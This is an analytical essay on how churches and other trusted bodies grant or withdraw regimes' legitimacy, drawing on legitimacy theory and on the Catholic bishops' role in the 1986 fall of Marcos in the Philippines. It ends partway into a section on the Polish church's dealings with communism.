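# How churches, professions and media withdraw legitimacy from regimes, and whether AI could replace them

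## What it means to give or withdraw legitimacy

Political legitimacy is the belief that a ruler has the right to govern and to be obeyed. Governments have long turned to respected outsiders to encourage this belief. Bishops crown a king or pray for a president, lawyers' and doctors' associations work openly with a new government, and journalists report its acts as those of the lawful authority. The same groups can later declare that a ruler has no right to govern, as Catholic bishops did in the Philippines in 1986 and an association of doctors, journalists and other professionals did in Sudan before Omar al-Bashir fell in 2019. Scholars disagree about how much such statements matter to a government that still has an army. Software can now write a sermon or imitate a bishop's voice, so a newer question is whether a ruler could use artificial intelligence in place of the bishop.

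### Legitimacy, pillars and legitimators

The economists Greif and Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. The more people accept that a ruler may govern and deserves obedience, the more legitimate the ruler is. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, whether or not they are right. It differs from both popularity and effectiveness. Several American presidents have had approval ratings well below 40%, yet hardly anyone doubted that they were the rightful president. Greif and Rubin contrast James Buchanan, one of the least effective presidents, whom most of the population thought legitimate, with his successor Abraham Lincoln, one of the most effective, whom many Southern Democrats thought illegitimate.

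A ruler with soldiers can make people pay taxes without legitimacy, but force is expensive. Police, prisons and inspectors cost money even in a year when nobody breaks the law, because a threat deters people only if they can see that the ruler can carry it out. Someone who believes she owes the tax pays it without an inspector. Threats also fail when a ruler most needs them. During an invasion, for example, subjects have reason to doubt that the government will survive to punish them, but a sense of duty does not depend on the government's prospects.

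Activists who study how dictatorships fall use another term, pillar of support, for an institution whose cooperation a regime needs. *Pillars of Support* (Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues, 2007), a training text for nonviolent movements, takes the idea from the political theorist Gene Sharp. Sharp argued that a ruler cannot personally collect the taxes, print the money or keep the trains running, and so depends on the organisations whose members do. The text's list of pillars includes the police, the army, the civil service, schools, organised religion, the media and business. These institutions mostly supply work. A later definition, in the law and policy journal Just Security, puts legitimacy first among the things pillars supply, before knowledge, skills, money and coercive power, and counts professional associations as pillars.

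A legitimator, which Greif and Rubin call a "legitimating agent", is a person or body whose public statements affect whether others think a ruler is legitimate. A railway union is a pillar but not much of a legitimator, since the government needs the trains to run but people don't look to train drivers to judge who the rightful president is. A retired archbishop may be a legitimator with no organisation to withdraw. Churches, medical associations and broadcasters are often both pillars and legitimators, which makes their cases hard to interpret afterwards. A doctors' strike, for example, closes clinics as well as expressing the doctors' judgement of the government.

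These bodies are also sometimes divided internally. According to the article in Just Security, more than 150 Catholic bishops in Brazil signed a letter in July 2020 condemning the government of President Jair Bolsonaro, and bishops friendly to Bolsonaro joined in denouncing the signatories.

### What a ruler pays for an endorsement

Greif and Rubin's theory begins with a society's legitimacy principle, the shared rule about what gives someone the right to rule. The rule favours the last king's eldest legitimate son in many monarchies and the winner of a fair election in a democracy. No ruler can change the principle quickly, and it largely determines whose endorsement counts, such as a bishop's for a medieval king or an electoral commission's for an elected president.

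Each ruler comes to power with some legitimacy under that principle, and with some money and troops. If these secure enough obedience, the ruler needs no one else's support. Otherwise the ruler has to bargain, and offers a possible legitimator a say in present or future policy. In return the legitimator gives public approval, resources or both, and people comply more readily with the agreed policy. Afterwards the ruler may be tempted to break the agreement and enact a different policy. The legitimator can't take back money it has already handed over, but it can withdraw its approval, which gives it some hold over the ruler even though the ruler has all the soldiers.

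Asking a body for its approval also weakens a ruler later, because the ruler publicly accepts that the body is entitled to judge and so strengthens its position for the next time. Greif and Rubin conclude that a ruler with a weak claim should seek out a powerful legitimator despite these drawbacks, while a ruler with a strong claim or a full treasury should avoid one. They interpret English history this way. Henry VII, the first Tudor king, won the crown in battle and had a poor hereditary claim to it; after the break with the Catholic Church, the dynasty turned to Parliament for approval and built up its standing. The Stuarts, who inherited the throne in 1603 with a better claim by birth, found Parliament a burden, and Charles I tried to rule without it from 1629 to 1640.

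There is better data from Egypt between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries. The economist Eric Chaney, whose work Greif and Rubin discuss, found that the country's religious authorities were much less likely to lose their posts when the Nile ran unusually high or low. People went hungry in those years, and the ruler had too little to hand out. The sultan also gave way to pressure from the head judge and enforced decrees against prostitution, hashish and beer. We would expect this if a sultan short of grain was exchanging policy for approval. But he might have done the same if he simply feared that the judge would lead a riot, and we cannot tell from the record of dismissals which motive he had.

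A legitimator's endorsement works only if people think that it can tell whether the ruler meets the conditions and that it could have refused. A body the ruler controls could not have refused. Greif and Rubin call its praise cheap talk, because the speaker risks nothing by giving it and would give it whether or not it was true. Condemnation from the same body is more credible, because the speaker could lose a salary, an office or worse, and would hardly take that risk without a strong reason. So a dependent body can do little to make a ruler legitimate but a good deal to make one illegitimate. A ruler who grants a church too many favours may therefore weaken the value of its support, because people start to see the church as part of the state.

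### How a condemnation changes what people believe

An example with invented figures makes the difference between the two kinds of statement clearer. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the government stole an election. She also thinks that the bishops, who are cautious, would have a 40% chance of condemning a stolen election and a 2% chance of condemning an honest one. In 1,000 such elections, 500 would be stolen, and the bishops would condemn 200 of those and 10 of the 500 honest ones. Since 200 of the 210 condemned elections would be stolen, the voter should raise her estimate to about 95% when she hears a condemnation.

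An opposition party behaves differently. Say it condemns a stolen election with probability 0.95 and an honest one with probability 0.85, since losing parties tend to complain. In the same 1,000 elections it condemns 475 stolen ones and 425 honest ones, and its condemnation moves the voter only from 50% to about 53%. The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds:

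odds of theft after hearing the condemnation = odds before × (chance of condemning a stolen election ÷ chance of condemning an honest one)

The ratio in brackets is 20 for the bishops and about 1.1 for the party. The party denounces stolen elections more than twice as often as the bishops do, but the bishops have their influence because they so rarely denounce honest ones.

A body that the regime runs, such as an official council of clergy, praises the election either way, so the ratio for its praise is exactly 1 and the voter stays at 50%. The last row of the table is more realistic and allows a small chance of rebellion.

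| Speaker | Chance of condemning a stolen election | Chance of condemning an honest election | Voter's estimate of theft after a condemnation | Voter's estimate if no condemnation comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishops | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |
| Opposition party | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Regime-run body that never rebels | 0 | 0 | does not arise | 50% |
| Regime-run body that rebels very rarely | 0.02 | 0.001 | 95% | just under 50% |

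The rebellious official council rarely speaks out, but when it does, it is as persuasive as the bishops. Its usual support for the government has almost no effect on the voter. The reverse is true of the opposition party. The voter learns little from its complaints, but her suspicion falls by half if it accepts defeat, because doing so goes against its own interest. Silence from the bishops also helps the government somewhat, which may be why a regime that cannot get a church's blessing will often settle for its silence.

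The effect of a condemnation depends on what the listener thinks of the speaker. If the government persuades the voter that the bishops are partisans who would condemn an honest election one time in five, their condemnation raises her suspicion of fraud to only 67%. A regime under criticism therefore has good reason to attack its critics' reputation as well as their claims. A trusted body can also persuade people whom the opposition cannot. If a government supporter begins with a 10% suspicion of fraud, the bishops' condemnation raises it to 69%, while the opposition party's raises it to 11%.

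Real listeners are less orderly than the calculation assumes, and only experiments can show how far an endorsement moves them. The calculation also assumes that the bishops really made the statement, and a voter who suspects a forgery has to give it less weight. News of a stolen election damages the ruler's legitimacy only where the legitimacy principle is a fair vote, which it was not under Henry VII.

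### How a condemnation changes what people do

A voter may be certain that the government cheated and still stay at home. People who dislike their rulers tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, a habit that the economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls preference falsification. In Kuran's model each person privately stands somewhere between 0, full agreement with the government, and 1, full agreement with the opposition. Call this position *x*, and call the share of society that the person expects to side openly with the opposition *S*. The two choices are then worth:

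- supporting the government: f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)
- supporting the opposition: F(*S*) + N(*x*)

The f and F terms stand for the rewards of belonging to a camp, which grow with the camp's size. The N terms stand for the comfort of saying what one thinks, which grows as the public position comes closer to the private one. Nobody in the model expects to change the outcome alone, so the hope of doing so does not affect anyone's choice. When *S* rises, the government's side becomes less attractive and the opposition's more so, and some people switch sides without changing their private opinions. Each switch raises *S* further for everyone else.

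This could explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. Kuran's main example is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the Shah's eventual successor, was privately telling close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. *Now out of Never*, a later article by Kuran, applies the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had concealed their hostility and so misled one another about the chances of an uprising. The theory is hard to test because nobody could observe the hidden opinions at the time, and Kuran warns that almost any explanation of a revolution looks convincing afterwards.

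*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already explained how such a chain of decisions continues or stops. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, only the first person riots. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, even though the two crowds differ by only one person.

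A smaller invented crowd shows how a legitimator can affect a protest. Ten people are each willing to join once a certain number have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with threshold 0 goes out, and those with thresholds 1 and 2 follow. The protest then stops growing at three people, because everyone else is waiting for at least four. Suppose a cardinal's public appeal now lowers one of the two thresholds of 4 to 3. That person joins as the fourth, followed by the other person with threshold 4, then the person with threshold 5, and so on until all ten are protesting. The appeal has added seven people to the protest by making one of them slightly more willing to join.

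The appeal might just as easily have added no one. If the cardinal had lowered the thresholds of the last four people by one each, to 5, 6, 7 and 8, they would have been more willing to join, but the protest would still have stopped at three people. The effect of an appeal depends on whom it reaches and how close others already are to joining, and neither the cardinal nor the police can know much about that beforehand. The same endorsement might bring down one government and have no effect on a neighbouring one. Granovetter does not try to explain where thresholds come from, so the claim that a cardinal can lower one needs other support.

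In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Chwe (2001) studies coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others act too. Hearing a message is not enough to solve such a problem. Chwe gives the example of two colleagues separated on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both to come for a drink. Each would get off if the other did, but one hears the shout, cannot tell whether the other heard it, and so stays on the bus. Even if both heard, and each could see that the other had, one might still doubt that the other knew this. They need common knowledge: both know about the invitation, both know that the other knows, both know that the other knows this, and so on.

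If bishops sent a letter privately to every household in a country, it could change many opinions without creating common knowledge, since no household could be sure that its neighbours had read it. If priests read the same letter aloud at Mass, everyone in the pews sees everyone else listening. Censors seem to understand the difference, since Chwe observes that they typically restrict public communication most severely. In *Religion, political legitimacy, and complexity*, Rubin (2025) argues that legitimacy needs common knowledge about who may rule and who may confer that right, and that religious authorities have been particularly good at producing this knowledge.

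Governments use this mechanism as well. Coronations, inaugurations and military parades let subjects see one another watching, and Greif and Rubin note that people may then publicly affirm a ruler whose claim they privately reject. A ruler can survive if people generally think that everyone else accepts the claim. Such rule is fragile, because a public contradiction from someone whom everybody is known to trust can undermine that impression even if it tells nobody anything new about the ruler. In Kuran's terms, such a statement may raise *S* without changing *x*. Kuran similarly describes leaders as people unusually able to detect a regime's vulnerability and help expose it.

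### Przeworski's objection

The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubts that legitimacy explains much about why governments last or fall. As Mainwaring (1989) describes his argument in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, people obey governments for reasons unrelated to a right to rule. They are afraid, they benefit from obeying, or it does not occur to them that things could be different. A government can therefore survive for many years after its subjects stop believing in its right to rule. In Przeworski's view, it falls when somebody organises an alternative, which usually begins when a quarrel inside the ruling group leads one faction to look for allies outside.

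Przeworski's paper, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, describes the choice facing a regime insider. Some number of insiders, *k*, must move together for a political opening to succeed. An insider who moves when too few others do can expect very unpleasant consequences, while one who stays put when *k* others move ends up on the losing side. Insiders therefore watch for signs of what the rest will do, and their behaviour can change quickly even when their interests stay the same. This resembles Granovetter's model of crowds, with ministers and generals in place of protesters.

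Przeworski lists several events that might serve as the sign, among them the approaching death of a regime's founder, an economic crisis and foreign pressure. He includes a loss of legitimacy only if it is more than a change in "individual states of mind" and sends a clear message that something has to be done. A legitimator could meet that condition. When a bishops' conference declares an election void, it turns millions of private doubts into a public event, and every general knows that the other generals have read the declaration. The conference may also help to organise the alternative directly by telling scattered opponents whom to support. The objection is therefore a good one against the idea that governments fall because people stop believing in them, but it is much weaker against the idea that a trusted body's public statement can help to bring them down.

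Mainwaring goes further and argues that belief in a regime's right to rule matters to its survival. Repression needs a cohesive army and police, and that cohesion is likely to weaken once powerful people inside the regime stop believing that it ought to rule. Self-interest can hold a coalition together while there are benefits to share, but every government goes through years when there are none. Mainwaring agrees with Przeworski that a crisis of legitimacy is not sufficient to end a regime, but maintains that it may be necessary. He also concedes that an authoritarian government can withstand low legitimacy among the rest of the population if the army is its main support and remains united. A condemnation by bishops or doctors may therefore leave the government in place if it persuades everyone except the officers.

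## The Philippines: the bishops' verdict on the 1986 election

Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines since 1965, declared martial law on 21 September 1972. He jailed thousands of opponents, abolished Congress and curbed the press. About 80% of Filipinos were at least nominally Catholic, so the Catholic Bishops' Conference of the Philippines (CBCP) was better placed than any other institution outside the state to give his rule legitimacy or withhold it. Its leaders did not oppose him. Five days after the declaration, the conference's Administrative Council issued a letter accepting that the government had a right and a duty to protect the nation. The letter asked officials to use restraint and told Catholics to keep calm and obey the law. Robredillo's *Challenges of the Times and the CBCP's Responses* describes the conference as generally silent for the next three years. When the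 bishops did approach the government, it was mostly to discuss the church's own schools, priests and radio stations.

In February 1986 the same conference told Catholics that a government like Marcos's had no moral basis. Twelve days later he was gone.

### How the bishops changed their minds

The bishops first disagreed in public in 1976, when their Administrative Council told Catholics they had a moral duty to vote in a referendum Marcos had called for October. Fourteen bishops signed a declaration calling the referendum "a vicious farce", and twelve disputed the council's right to make its statement. Many voters stayed away, and the government acted against the church with deportations, raids, arrests of lay workers and the closure of radio stations and publications. The bishops talked through their differences at a colloquium and in January 1977 issued a joint letter that sharply criticised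 the government's treatment of minorities and its harassment of local church communities. For the next few years the bishops condemned abuses but still dealt with the government as the lawful one, a policy that Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, called "critical collaboration".

In *Valentine's Day gift from the bishops*, Dionisio credits the change to the priests, nuns and lay Catholics who spent thirteen years living and working among the regime's victims, and sometimes died with them. She argues that the bishops learned through these people to see the dictatorship as its victims did. Dionisio works for a church research institute and writes with open affection for the bishops. Another, less flattering explanation is that by 1982 the government was arresting priests and raiding church institutions, so the bishops were defending their own people as well as the poor.

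Relations between the bishops and the government worsened in 1983. In February the bishops published a letter about arbitrary arrest, torture and corruption, and that year they also left a joint church-military committee that monitored arrests. In August an assassin killed Benigno Aquino, Marcos's best-known opponent, on the tarmac at Manila airport. An independent board of inquiry implicated members of the military, but a court acquitted the accused officers in December 1985 and blamed a communist gunman. Marcos had formally lifted martial law in 1981, but almost every joint letter the bishops wrote between 1983 and 1986 dealt with martial law or its effects. The bishops occasionally got results. In July 1984 they denounced the "secret marshals", whom Marcos had virtually licensed to kill, and he later disbanded them.

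### The election and the two counts

Marcos called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986, and the main opposition parties united behind Corazon Aquino, Benigno's widow. In a letter of 28 December 1985, Cardinal Sin told Catholics that taking part would be an exercise of their faith as well as a political act. On 25 January the whole bishops' conference issued "We Must Obey God Rather Than Men", warning that the vote-buying, false counting and killings of earlier elections were returning "in a concerted manner". The bishops named no candidate, but they urged teachers, who helped run the polling stations, to resist bribes, and reminded soldiers that they owed allegiance to the flag and the people, not to any individual.

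The bishops also gave their "wholehearted support" to the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL), which business people had founded before the 1984 parliamentary election to guard against fraud. A bishop co-chaired it, and in 1986 it mobilised more than 500,000 volunteers. Many parishes collected money for it and helped it recruit, according to the National Democratic Institute and National Republican Institute's *A Path to Democratic Renewal*, the report of 44 election observers from 19 countries.

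The chairman of the government's Commission on Elections heard the January letter at Mass in Manila Cathedral. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippine Catholic Church issues sharp warning against election fraud*, Cardinal Sin urged the commission at that Mass to grant NAMFREL's request, presumably to run its own count. The chairman said afterwards that he did not know which demands the cardinal meant. The commission agreed to parallel counts only on 5 February, 36 hours before the vote, and its elaborate rules slowed the volunteers down.

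The two counts soon disagreed about who was winning.

| Who counted | Date | Share of precincts | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Elections | 9 February | 28.2% | Marcos, by 150,000 votes |
| NAMFREL | 9 February | 46.2% | Aquino, by 750,000 votes |
| National Assembly (the official result) | 15 February | nearly all | Marcos, by about 53% to 47% |
| NAMFREL | 17 February | 69.03% | Aquino, by 715,045 votes |

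Late on 9 February, computer operators walked out of the commission's tabulation centre, more than fifteen of them according to the observers and about thirty according to the commission. At half past one in the morning they held a press conference in a Manila church, where they said the commission was leaving out returns from areas that Aquino was winning. Their spokeswoman, Linda Kapunan, later said the figures on their printouts had not matched those on the public tally board. The head of the centre, Pedro Baraoidan, replied that he had begun to include summary results, which the operators' program could not handle, without telling them. He also thought they had planned the walkout, because people in the gallery had been shouting Aquino's nickname and reporters were waiting outside.

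A committee of the commission accepted Baraoidan's explanation without hearing the operators, who were in hiding and would not meet it. The observers thought the walkout supported their distrust of the official figures but acknowledged that it supplied no statistical evidence. The walkout's effect on opinion may not have depended on statistics. The operators worked on the government's own count, had no obvious reason to sabotage their careers, and had gone into hiding. People in that position seldom accuse their employer of fraud. They also stopped the official count for about twenty hours by taking disks and passwords with them.

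NAMFREL's figures did not prove that Aquino had won. They covered about 14.3 million votes, while the official total was about 20.2 million. If the other 5.9 million were genuine, Marcos needed roughly 56% of them to overtake her, and some came from provinces where local officials had shut out NAMFREL's volunteers. Neither count could include people who could not vote because their names were missing from the register. NAMFREL's chairman estimated that 3.3 million people had been disenfranchised, but he assumed that turnout, which was 77%, should have matched the 89% of 1984. People who wanted to know whether the election had been honest still needed a judgement from somebody trustworthy.

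### The statement of 13 February

According to Time, 104 bishops spent two days on their statement and rewrote it three times. Dionisio reports that, by tradition at her institute, Bishop Francisco Claver, one of its founders, wrote the first draft there. In the final text, the bishops called the election "unparalleled in the fraudulence" of its conduct and listed four kinds of abuse: the disenfranchisement of voters, vote-buying, tampering with returns, and intimidation that extended to murder.

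The bishops then argued from the general rule that "a government that assumes or retains power through fraudulent means has no moral basis", because taking power in this way is equivalent to seizing it by force. Such a government is "in possession of power" but cannot command its citizens' allegiance. It has a duty to undo the wrong. If it will not, the people have a duty to make it do so, using only non-violent means. The bishops told Catholics to form their own judgement about the election and, if they agreed with the bishops, to join with others in deciding what to do.

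The bishops applied the ordinary democratic rule that a government must win a fair vote. A Protestant or an atheist could accept that rule, and so could a Marcos supporter who believed he had won. The bishops' authority was therefore needed mainly for the factual claim that the government had not won fairly. They were unusually well placed to make that claim because they had priests in parishes across the country and close ties to the volunteers at the polls. They named neither Marcos nor Aquino and did not declare her president, but they praised the computer operators and asked whether other "men and women of conscience" would come forward in the assembly, the commission and the military.

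A Marcos loyalist could object that the bishops had reached their verdict before the election. They had criticised the government for years, had predicted fraud, and had backed NAMFREL, which the ruling party accused of helping Aquino. The observers saw some NAMFREL volunteers flashing the opposition's hand sign or singing its anthem, but found that nearly all had behaved impartially. The government had tried to use this suspicion against the clergy during the campaign. The commission resolved only one complaint about improper campaigning before election day. It came from the ruling party and concerned religious organisations, and the commission responded by warning religious leaders not to coerce their subordinates.

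But the bishops had never gone this far before, and they had reason to hesitate. The state had already raided and arrested church workers, and the Vatican took the conference to task for the statement. Rappler calls it the strongest in the conference's history. The bishops were also willing to condemn the election before the official result existed. The assembly proclaimed Marcos the winner at 11.27 p.m. on 15 February, two days after the date on the bishops' text. (Robredillo puts the proclamation on 12 February, but the observers attached the assembly's own papers to their report.)

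Dionisio first heard the statement on the night of 14 February, at a Mass on a university football field for Evelio Javier, an opposition politician whom gunmen had killed three days before. Hundreds of mourners listened and applauded at the end. Two days later Aquino held a huge rally and called for a boycott of banks, businesses and newspapers belonging to Marcos and his friends. Share prices and the peso began to fall, but the government stayed in power. When the last of the foreign observers left on 19 February, the delegation expected months of internal strife, which the communist guerrillas were most likely to win.

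### From the mutiny to Marcos's flight

On Saturday 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the acting chief of staff, General Fidel Ramos, resigned and called on Marcos to step down. They and their followers occupied two military camps on either side of Epifanio de los Santos Avenue (EDSA), a Manila highway. A White House statement that day quoted both men (Reagan Library, 1986). Enrile said that the people's mandate did not belong to the regime and that he personally knew of massive vote-rigging. Ramos said that his conscience troubled him.

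The two men gave the same reasons as the bishops, nine days after the bishops had appealed to consciences in the military. The bishops' statement may not have caused the mutiny, since reformist officers had been organising inside the armed forces since before the election, and anyone who breaks with a ruler has an interest in giving a respectable motive. But the statement had at least given the two men a motive they could expect the public to recognise.

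Cardinal Sin spoke that night on Radio Veritas, a church-owned station. *#INQStory Cardinal Sin calls on Filipinos to support Ramos and Enrile* gives the time as 11 p.m. and a text only a few sentences long. Sin told listeners that Ramos and Enrile had stated their position on the government's legitimacy and that the rebels were asking for food and public backing. He invited anyone willing to help to go ahead, and asked everyone to keep listening. He names no place in this text, though later accounts often have him calling people to EDSA or to one of the camps. People learned where to go from the station's continuous reports on the rebels and on troop movements. Listeners also knew that a great many others had just heard the same invitation, knowledge that Chwe's two bus passengers lacked.

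In his second appeal, Cardinal Sin told soldiers that Filipinos were not the kind of people to kill one another, and asked them not to let anyone use them. *#INQStory Cardinal Sin appeals to military to not use violence against people* (2015) dates this broadcast to 3.07 a.m. on Sunday. The hour may be wrong, because Sin complains in the broadcast of tanks threatening the people, and the best-known confrontation with tanks came that afternoon.

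The US State Department's human rights report for 1985 described Radio Veritas as the only independent source of radio coverage, and found that all the television stations appeared to follow government guidance. According to GMA News' *Day Two*, government troops knocked out the station's main transmitter at dawn on Sunday. The staff switched to a weaker standby, which failed by nightfall, and shortly after midnight they resumed broadcasting from a secret location under the name Radio Bandido. The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippine combatants take to the airwaves* puts the first attack on Saturday, but Sin was still broadcasting late on Saturday night, so Sunday is more likely.

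On Sunday afternoon a column of marines with tanks came within about two kilometres of the camps. Nuns with rosaries knelt in front of the vehicles while other civilians linked arms and appealed to the marines to join them. The commander, Brigadier General Artemio Tadiar, threatened the crowd, but it did not move, and the marines eventually withdrew. Soldiers who might have fired on demonstrators had to consider driving over nuns while their comrades watched. The clergy were only part of the crowd, though, and nobody can tell whether Tadiar would have given a different order without them.

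Marcos was giving a televised press conference on Monday morning when rebel troops captured the station and cut him off. Several officers told The Christian Science Monitor that they decided to defect when they saw only three generals with him. He may have had other loyal generals elsewhere, but the officers, like the regime insiders Przeworski describes, were looking for signs of what their colleagues would do, and seeing so few generals suggested that support for Marcos was weak. The same morning Radio Veritas wrongly reported that he had already fled, to the delight of many listeners. He left for Hawaii with American help on Tuesday 25 February.

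### How much the church contributed

The timing suggests that the mutiny mattered more than the bishops' statement. Marcos kept control of the army for nine days after the statement, but he left office three days after two of the army's leaders, Enrile and Ramos, deserted him. This is what we would expect from Mainwaring's argument about the armed forces. If Enrile and Ramos had stayed loyal, the boycott might have gone on for months, as the observers predicted.

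The mutineers were vulnerable, and the crowd protected them. The church's influence is easiest to see in the hours between Sin's first appeal and the marines' retreat, because he asked civilians to help a rebel minister and many did. Even so, it is not certain that they went because he asked. A week earlier, Aquino had drawn an enormous crowd with no mutiny to defend, and some people would surely have gone to the camps on the news alone. But that news reached them largely through a church station, and for most of that weekend the opposition had no comparable way to tell people that the rebels needed them.

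The effect of NAMFREL's count is harder to separate from the church's, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them. Parishes had helped to build the organisation, and without the bishops' support it would have had fewer volunteers and probably covered a smaller share of the precincts. The bishops, in turn, would have had only their priests' impressions of the fraud without NAMFREL's figures.

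American pressure came late. On 22 February, in response to the mutiny, the White House said that fraud by the ruling party had undermined the election's "credibility and legitimacy". By 24 February it was calling for a peaceful transition to a new government. This pressure encouraged Aquino's supporters and may well explain why Marcos left instead of fighting for his palace, but it cannot explain why civilians went out on Saturday night. The White House also said that it supported the "authoritative voices in the Philippines" that had called for non-violence. It did not name them, but they probably included the bishops.

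The size of the crowd is uncertain. *Beyond Nostalgia* (2026), an anniversary statement by the University Council of UP Diliman, a secular university, puts the number of participants at more than a million. *Forty years after the "Rosary revolution"* (2026), from the Catholic news agency Agenzia Fides, gives nearly two million, and *EDSA Kwarenta* (2026), from the Catholic education bodies CEAP and CBCP-ECCE, refers to "millions". None of them explains how people were counted, or whether the number refers to one moment or to everyone who came over four days. The causal argument does not depend on the total, because a few thousand determined people in the right street could have stopped Tadiar's column on Sunday afternoon, and GMA News describes a crowd of thousands that morning.

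These commemorations also differ over who deserves the credit. The university's statement puts its own students and staff at the forefront and treats the event as an assertion of popular sovereignty, while the Catholic educators call it a "Rosary miracle" and credit Sin, the bishops, Radio Veritas and the reformist soldiers. Sister Mary John Mananzan, a nun and prominent activist under martial law, told Gregorio in *The Catholic Church's place was at EDSA in 1986* that the church had only supported the president's opponents and that the people had toppled him. That seems right about the bishops' statement of 13 February, which gave Marcos's opponents a shared reason to act but did not sway his army. But she gives too little weight to Sin's broadcasts, which helped determine where those opponents were on the decisive night.

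### Estrada, the younger Marcos and the fortieth anniversary

Cardinal Sin used his influence again in 2001 to call for the removal of President Joseph Estrada, whom critics accused of plunder. Demonstrators returned to EDSA, and Estrada lost office. This time many in the church came to regret it. Gregorio cites an article from seven years later in which an official of the Manila archdiocese wrote that the bishops' conference recognised the uprising as a mistake that had "weakened political institutions". In a leaked diplomatic cable, a former president of the conference complained that Sin had sometimes gone too far into politics.

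In 1986 the bishops were defending the result of an election against a president who had tried to falsify it. But Estrada had won his election, so the church set aside the principle it had relied on fifteen years earlier when it helped remove him. The bishops were more cautious when President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo faced accusations of electoral fraud in 2005. They did not demand her resignation, but they did not encourage her to ignore those who did.

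By then Sin was dead, and the conference's influence was shrinking. In 2012 it fought a law to widen access to contraception and lost. When it denounced the killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs" in 2017, he responded with years of abuse, including a call to kill bishops. The conference then said little until 2019, when it asked Catholics to forgive it for taking so long to find its "collective voice". The sociologist Jayeel Cornelio told Gregorio that Sin had been a product of his time, when the church was the only institution that could match the regime's reach.

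In 2022 Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, ran for president. On 25 February, the anniversary of his father's flight, the bishops warned in the CBCP's *Truth will set you free* (2022) of "radical distortions" in accounts of martial law and the uprising. They recalled their statement of 13 February 1986 and complained of troll farms and a "pandemic of lies" on social media. Rappler reports that they held regional discussions, exchanged drafts, and approved the letter at a special assembly of all the bishops. They did not name Marcos. When a reporter asked whether his supporters might feel that the letter referred to them, Bishop Pablo Virgilio David, the conference's president, replied that if they felt so, it might be true.

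Five days before the 2022 vote, more than 1,200 Catholic bishops, priests and deacons endorsed Leni Robredo, the rival of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., but Marcos won. Catholic clergy were no longer the only religious voice in the campaign, because other religious leaders had supported Marcos, including those of Iglesia ni Cristo, a Christian church whose members vote as a bloc. Catholic clergy also no longer owned the only independent broadcaster, and voters could find more favorable accounts of his father's dictatorship on their phones.

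In 1986 the bishops asked Catholics to defend votes that most of them believed they had already cast for change, whereas in 2022 the clergy asked people to vote differently, which is a harder request and makes the clergy look more partisan. The 2022 result is therefore not a simple measure of how far the church had declined. The church's warning about history also gave no one grounds to reject the winner, because under the principle of 1986 a candidate who wins a fair vote has the right to govern, whatever the bishops think of his father.

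The bishops have accepted this in practice. They did not question Marcos's right to govern in the CBCP's *Pastoral Letter to Celebrate the 40th Anniversary of EDSA People Power*, which AsiaNews (2026) dates to 15 February. They confessed that Filipinos "have squandered the gift of EDSA" and become complicit in corruption, and they asked for a law against political dynasties, volunteer groups to monitor public money, and early voter education for the 2028 elections. On the anniversary, they launched a citizenship programme with a second letter (Manila Bulletin 2026, *CBCP launches 'Katipunan' formation program*). In June they backed a march for accountability at the People Power Monument on EDSA (Macairan 2026, *CBCP backs White Ribbon March*), and in September they repeated their demand for the dynasty law (Interaksyon 2026, *CBCP calls for anti-dynasty law*).

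The bishops' standing to make such demands is in dispute. A scandal over corruption in flood-control projects has drawn in the church, and *Superficial bishops* (2026), a Daily Tribune editorial of 17 November, questions both the bishops' response and donations to the church from people linked to the scandal. In 1986 Marcos's party could accuse the bishops of favouring Aquino, but a suspicion that the church has taken money from people it should be condemning may be harder to answer.

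## Poland: a church that bargained with communism and later helped its opponents

Poland's Catholic bishops dealt with a communist government for more than forty years and never issued a single verdict on it like the one the Filipino bishops passed on Marcos. They had little occasion to judge an election, since the communists rigged the vote of January 1947 and held no competitive one until 1989. *Making Godly Nations*, by the political scientists Grzymala-Busse and Slater, describes a different contest, over whether the party or the church truly represented the Polish nation. The party repeatedly sought the bishops' support, which they gave or withheld a little at a time.

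### The accord of 1950 and the truce of 1956

After the Second World War and the redrawing of Poland's borders, about 95% of the population was Catholic. According to Valkenier (1956), in *The Catholic Church in Communist Poland, 1945-1955*, the church at first opposed the new rulers openly. In 1947 the government tried to bypass the bishops by approaching the Vatican through friendly Catholic laymen, but the Pope would not receive them until the government had settled its differences with the Polish church. Cardinal August Hlond, the primate (Poland's senior bishop), died in October 1948, and his successor, Stefan Wyszyński, was younger and more willing to negotiate. During the talks the government seized the church's hospitals, its charity Caritas and about 375,000 acres of its land.

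The Polish bishops and the communist government signed a nineteen-point agreement on 14 April 1950. The bishops promised to teach respect for the state, to follow its foreign policy and not to oppose collective farming. In return, the government guaranteed freedom of worship, religious lessons in schools, a Catholic press and the Catholic University of Lublin. The bishops refused to include phrases such as "people's democracy" because they were trying to promise obedience without conceding that the communist system had a right to rule. Valkenier doubts that a church could support a government's foreign policy and still claim to have stayed out of its politics.

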